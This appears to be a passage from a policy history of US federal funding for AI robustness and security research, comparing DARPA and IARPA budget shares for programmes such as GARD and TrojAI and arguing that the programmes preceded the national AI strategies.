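The 2016 research plan had described attacks on machine learning as "cyber attacks", but DARPA budgeted for GARD under mathematics and computer science. Its cyber security project had a budget of about $256 million in 2019 and listed programmes on botnets, power grids and secure messaging, but none on attacks against trained models.

Searching for key words is not much better. A search for "robust" would return a $20 million programme on designing proteins and solar materials, and one for "adversarial" would return a programme on conflicting news reports. The description of Learning with Less Labels contains neither word, though its plans for 2020 included research on distribution shift, described as algorithms "robust to distributional mismatch". Brandeis worked partly on differential privacy, which also protects training data, but its purpose was to let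 organisations share information.

These choices can change the answer to Matheny's question. The next table shows two shares for DARPA in fiscal 2019, using three definitions of the total.

| What counts as the total | Amount | GARD alone | GARD and Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applied AI project and three machine-learning programmes in the mathematics project | $122.7 million | 5.0% | 19.2% |
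| Both projects in full | $285.5 million | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| Both budget documents in full, including electronics and materials | $827.6 million | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Only one of the six results is below 1%, and it uses a total that includes much besides AI. Matheny's figure could still be right for the government as a whole, because DARPA probably spent an unusually large share of its money on such problems. GARD's first-year budget would be about 0.6% of the $1.1 billion that the government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. That comparison mixes years and leaves out other security programmes, but it makes his figure look plausible.

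A year after Matheny's remark, CSET examined military spending on autonomy and AI, using the 2020 budget documents of the armed services and DARPA. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) found that estimates of AI spending vary with the definitions and measures chosen, and recommended that the Pentagon be clearer about its totals. It also found that most research programmes on autonomy and AI "don't mention safety and security attributes".

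This is better evidence of neglect than the 1% figure, because other people can read the same documents. But it counts programmes rather than money, and it can miss programmes that study a failure without using the expected words. Konaev and colleagues also left out IARPA, and with it two of the three security programmes in the 2019 research plan. Their finding supports the general complaint that safety and security were an afterthought in most military AI research, but it cannot show whether attacks received more money than accidents.

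### Programmes before strategies

If the strategies had caused the programmes, the strategies should have come first. For the most part they did not.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2016 | First White House research plan |
| Fiscal 2018 | Assured Autonomy already has $15.7 million |
| September 2018 | DARPA announces AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion |
| December 2018 | SAILS and TrojAI announced, according to the 2019 research plan |
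| 24 January and 6 February 2019 | First notice and formal announcement of GARD |
| 12 February 2019 | Pentagon publishes its AI strategy |
| June 2019 | Second White House research plan lists SAILS, TrojAI and GARD |
| March 2021 | Commission complains of "inadequate investment" |

The date of TrojAI's announcement is slightly uncertain. Reese and colleagues write that IARPA first announced it to possible participants at a meeting in February 2019. A public notice in December probably preceded the meeting. Either way, IARPA must have been planning the programme before the Pentagon published its strategy.

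The strategy's publication therefore cannot have prompted GARD, and almost certainly did not prompt the IARPA programmes. Drafts could have circulated inside the government earlier, since the strategy is dated 2018. But IARPA reports to the director of national intelligence, not the Pentagon, and DARPA gave a technical reason for GARD. In its budget document, DARPA described the programme as "expanding on technical challenges" in Lifelong Learning Machines, an earlier programme on systems that keep learning while in use.

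DARPA's managers also distinguished accidents from attacks, although the strategy did not. Peter Highnam, the agency's deputy director, described AI Next to senators in March 2019, in a hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021). His written statement has separate entries for "Robust AI", about poorly understood ways of failing, and "Adversarial AI", about altered inputs, corrupted data and attacks on software. In his spoken remarks he combined them as "robust AI, dealing with adversarial AI, both unintentional and intentional". The agency could evidently fund separate programmes on accidents and attacks even though its deputy director used one phrase for both.

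The 2016 research plan is more likely to have influenced these programmes, because it preceded them all and called for research on both uncertain environments and adversarial machine learning. Both the plan and Assured Autonomy use the phrase "uncertain environments". But the plan took its list of challenges from a 2015 Pentagon briefing on autonomy, so both may have borrowed the phrase from the Pentagon's own specialists. The plan may also have helped managers defend their proposals, which a list of dates would not show.

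The programmes probably shaped the wording of the 2019 plan, rather than the reverse. Its sentence about systems that "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing" covers the subjects of GARD, TrojAI and SAILS, in that order. Officials who already had a programme for each kind of attack had an obvious reason to describe the subject that way. The case is strong but not proved, because the research literature had long treated these as separate attacks, and the plan's wording could have come from there.

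Later requests for money were vaguer. The president's budget for fiscal 2025 requested a further $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on "trustworthy technology that operates reliably", according to DefenseScoop. The description does not specify whether the technology should withstand deserts, painted roofs or bad objectives. The same budget ended GARD's funding. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA programme that included adversarial robustness. The plan came out after GARD had ended, so the dates alone would not rule out the plan as the cause of a new programme.
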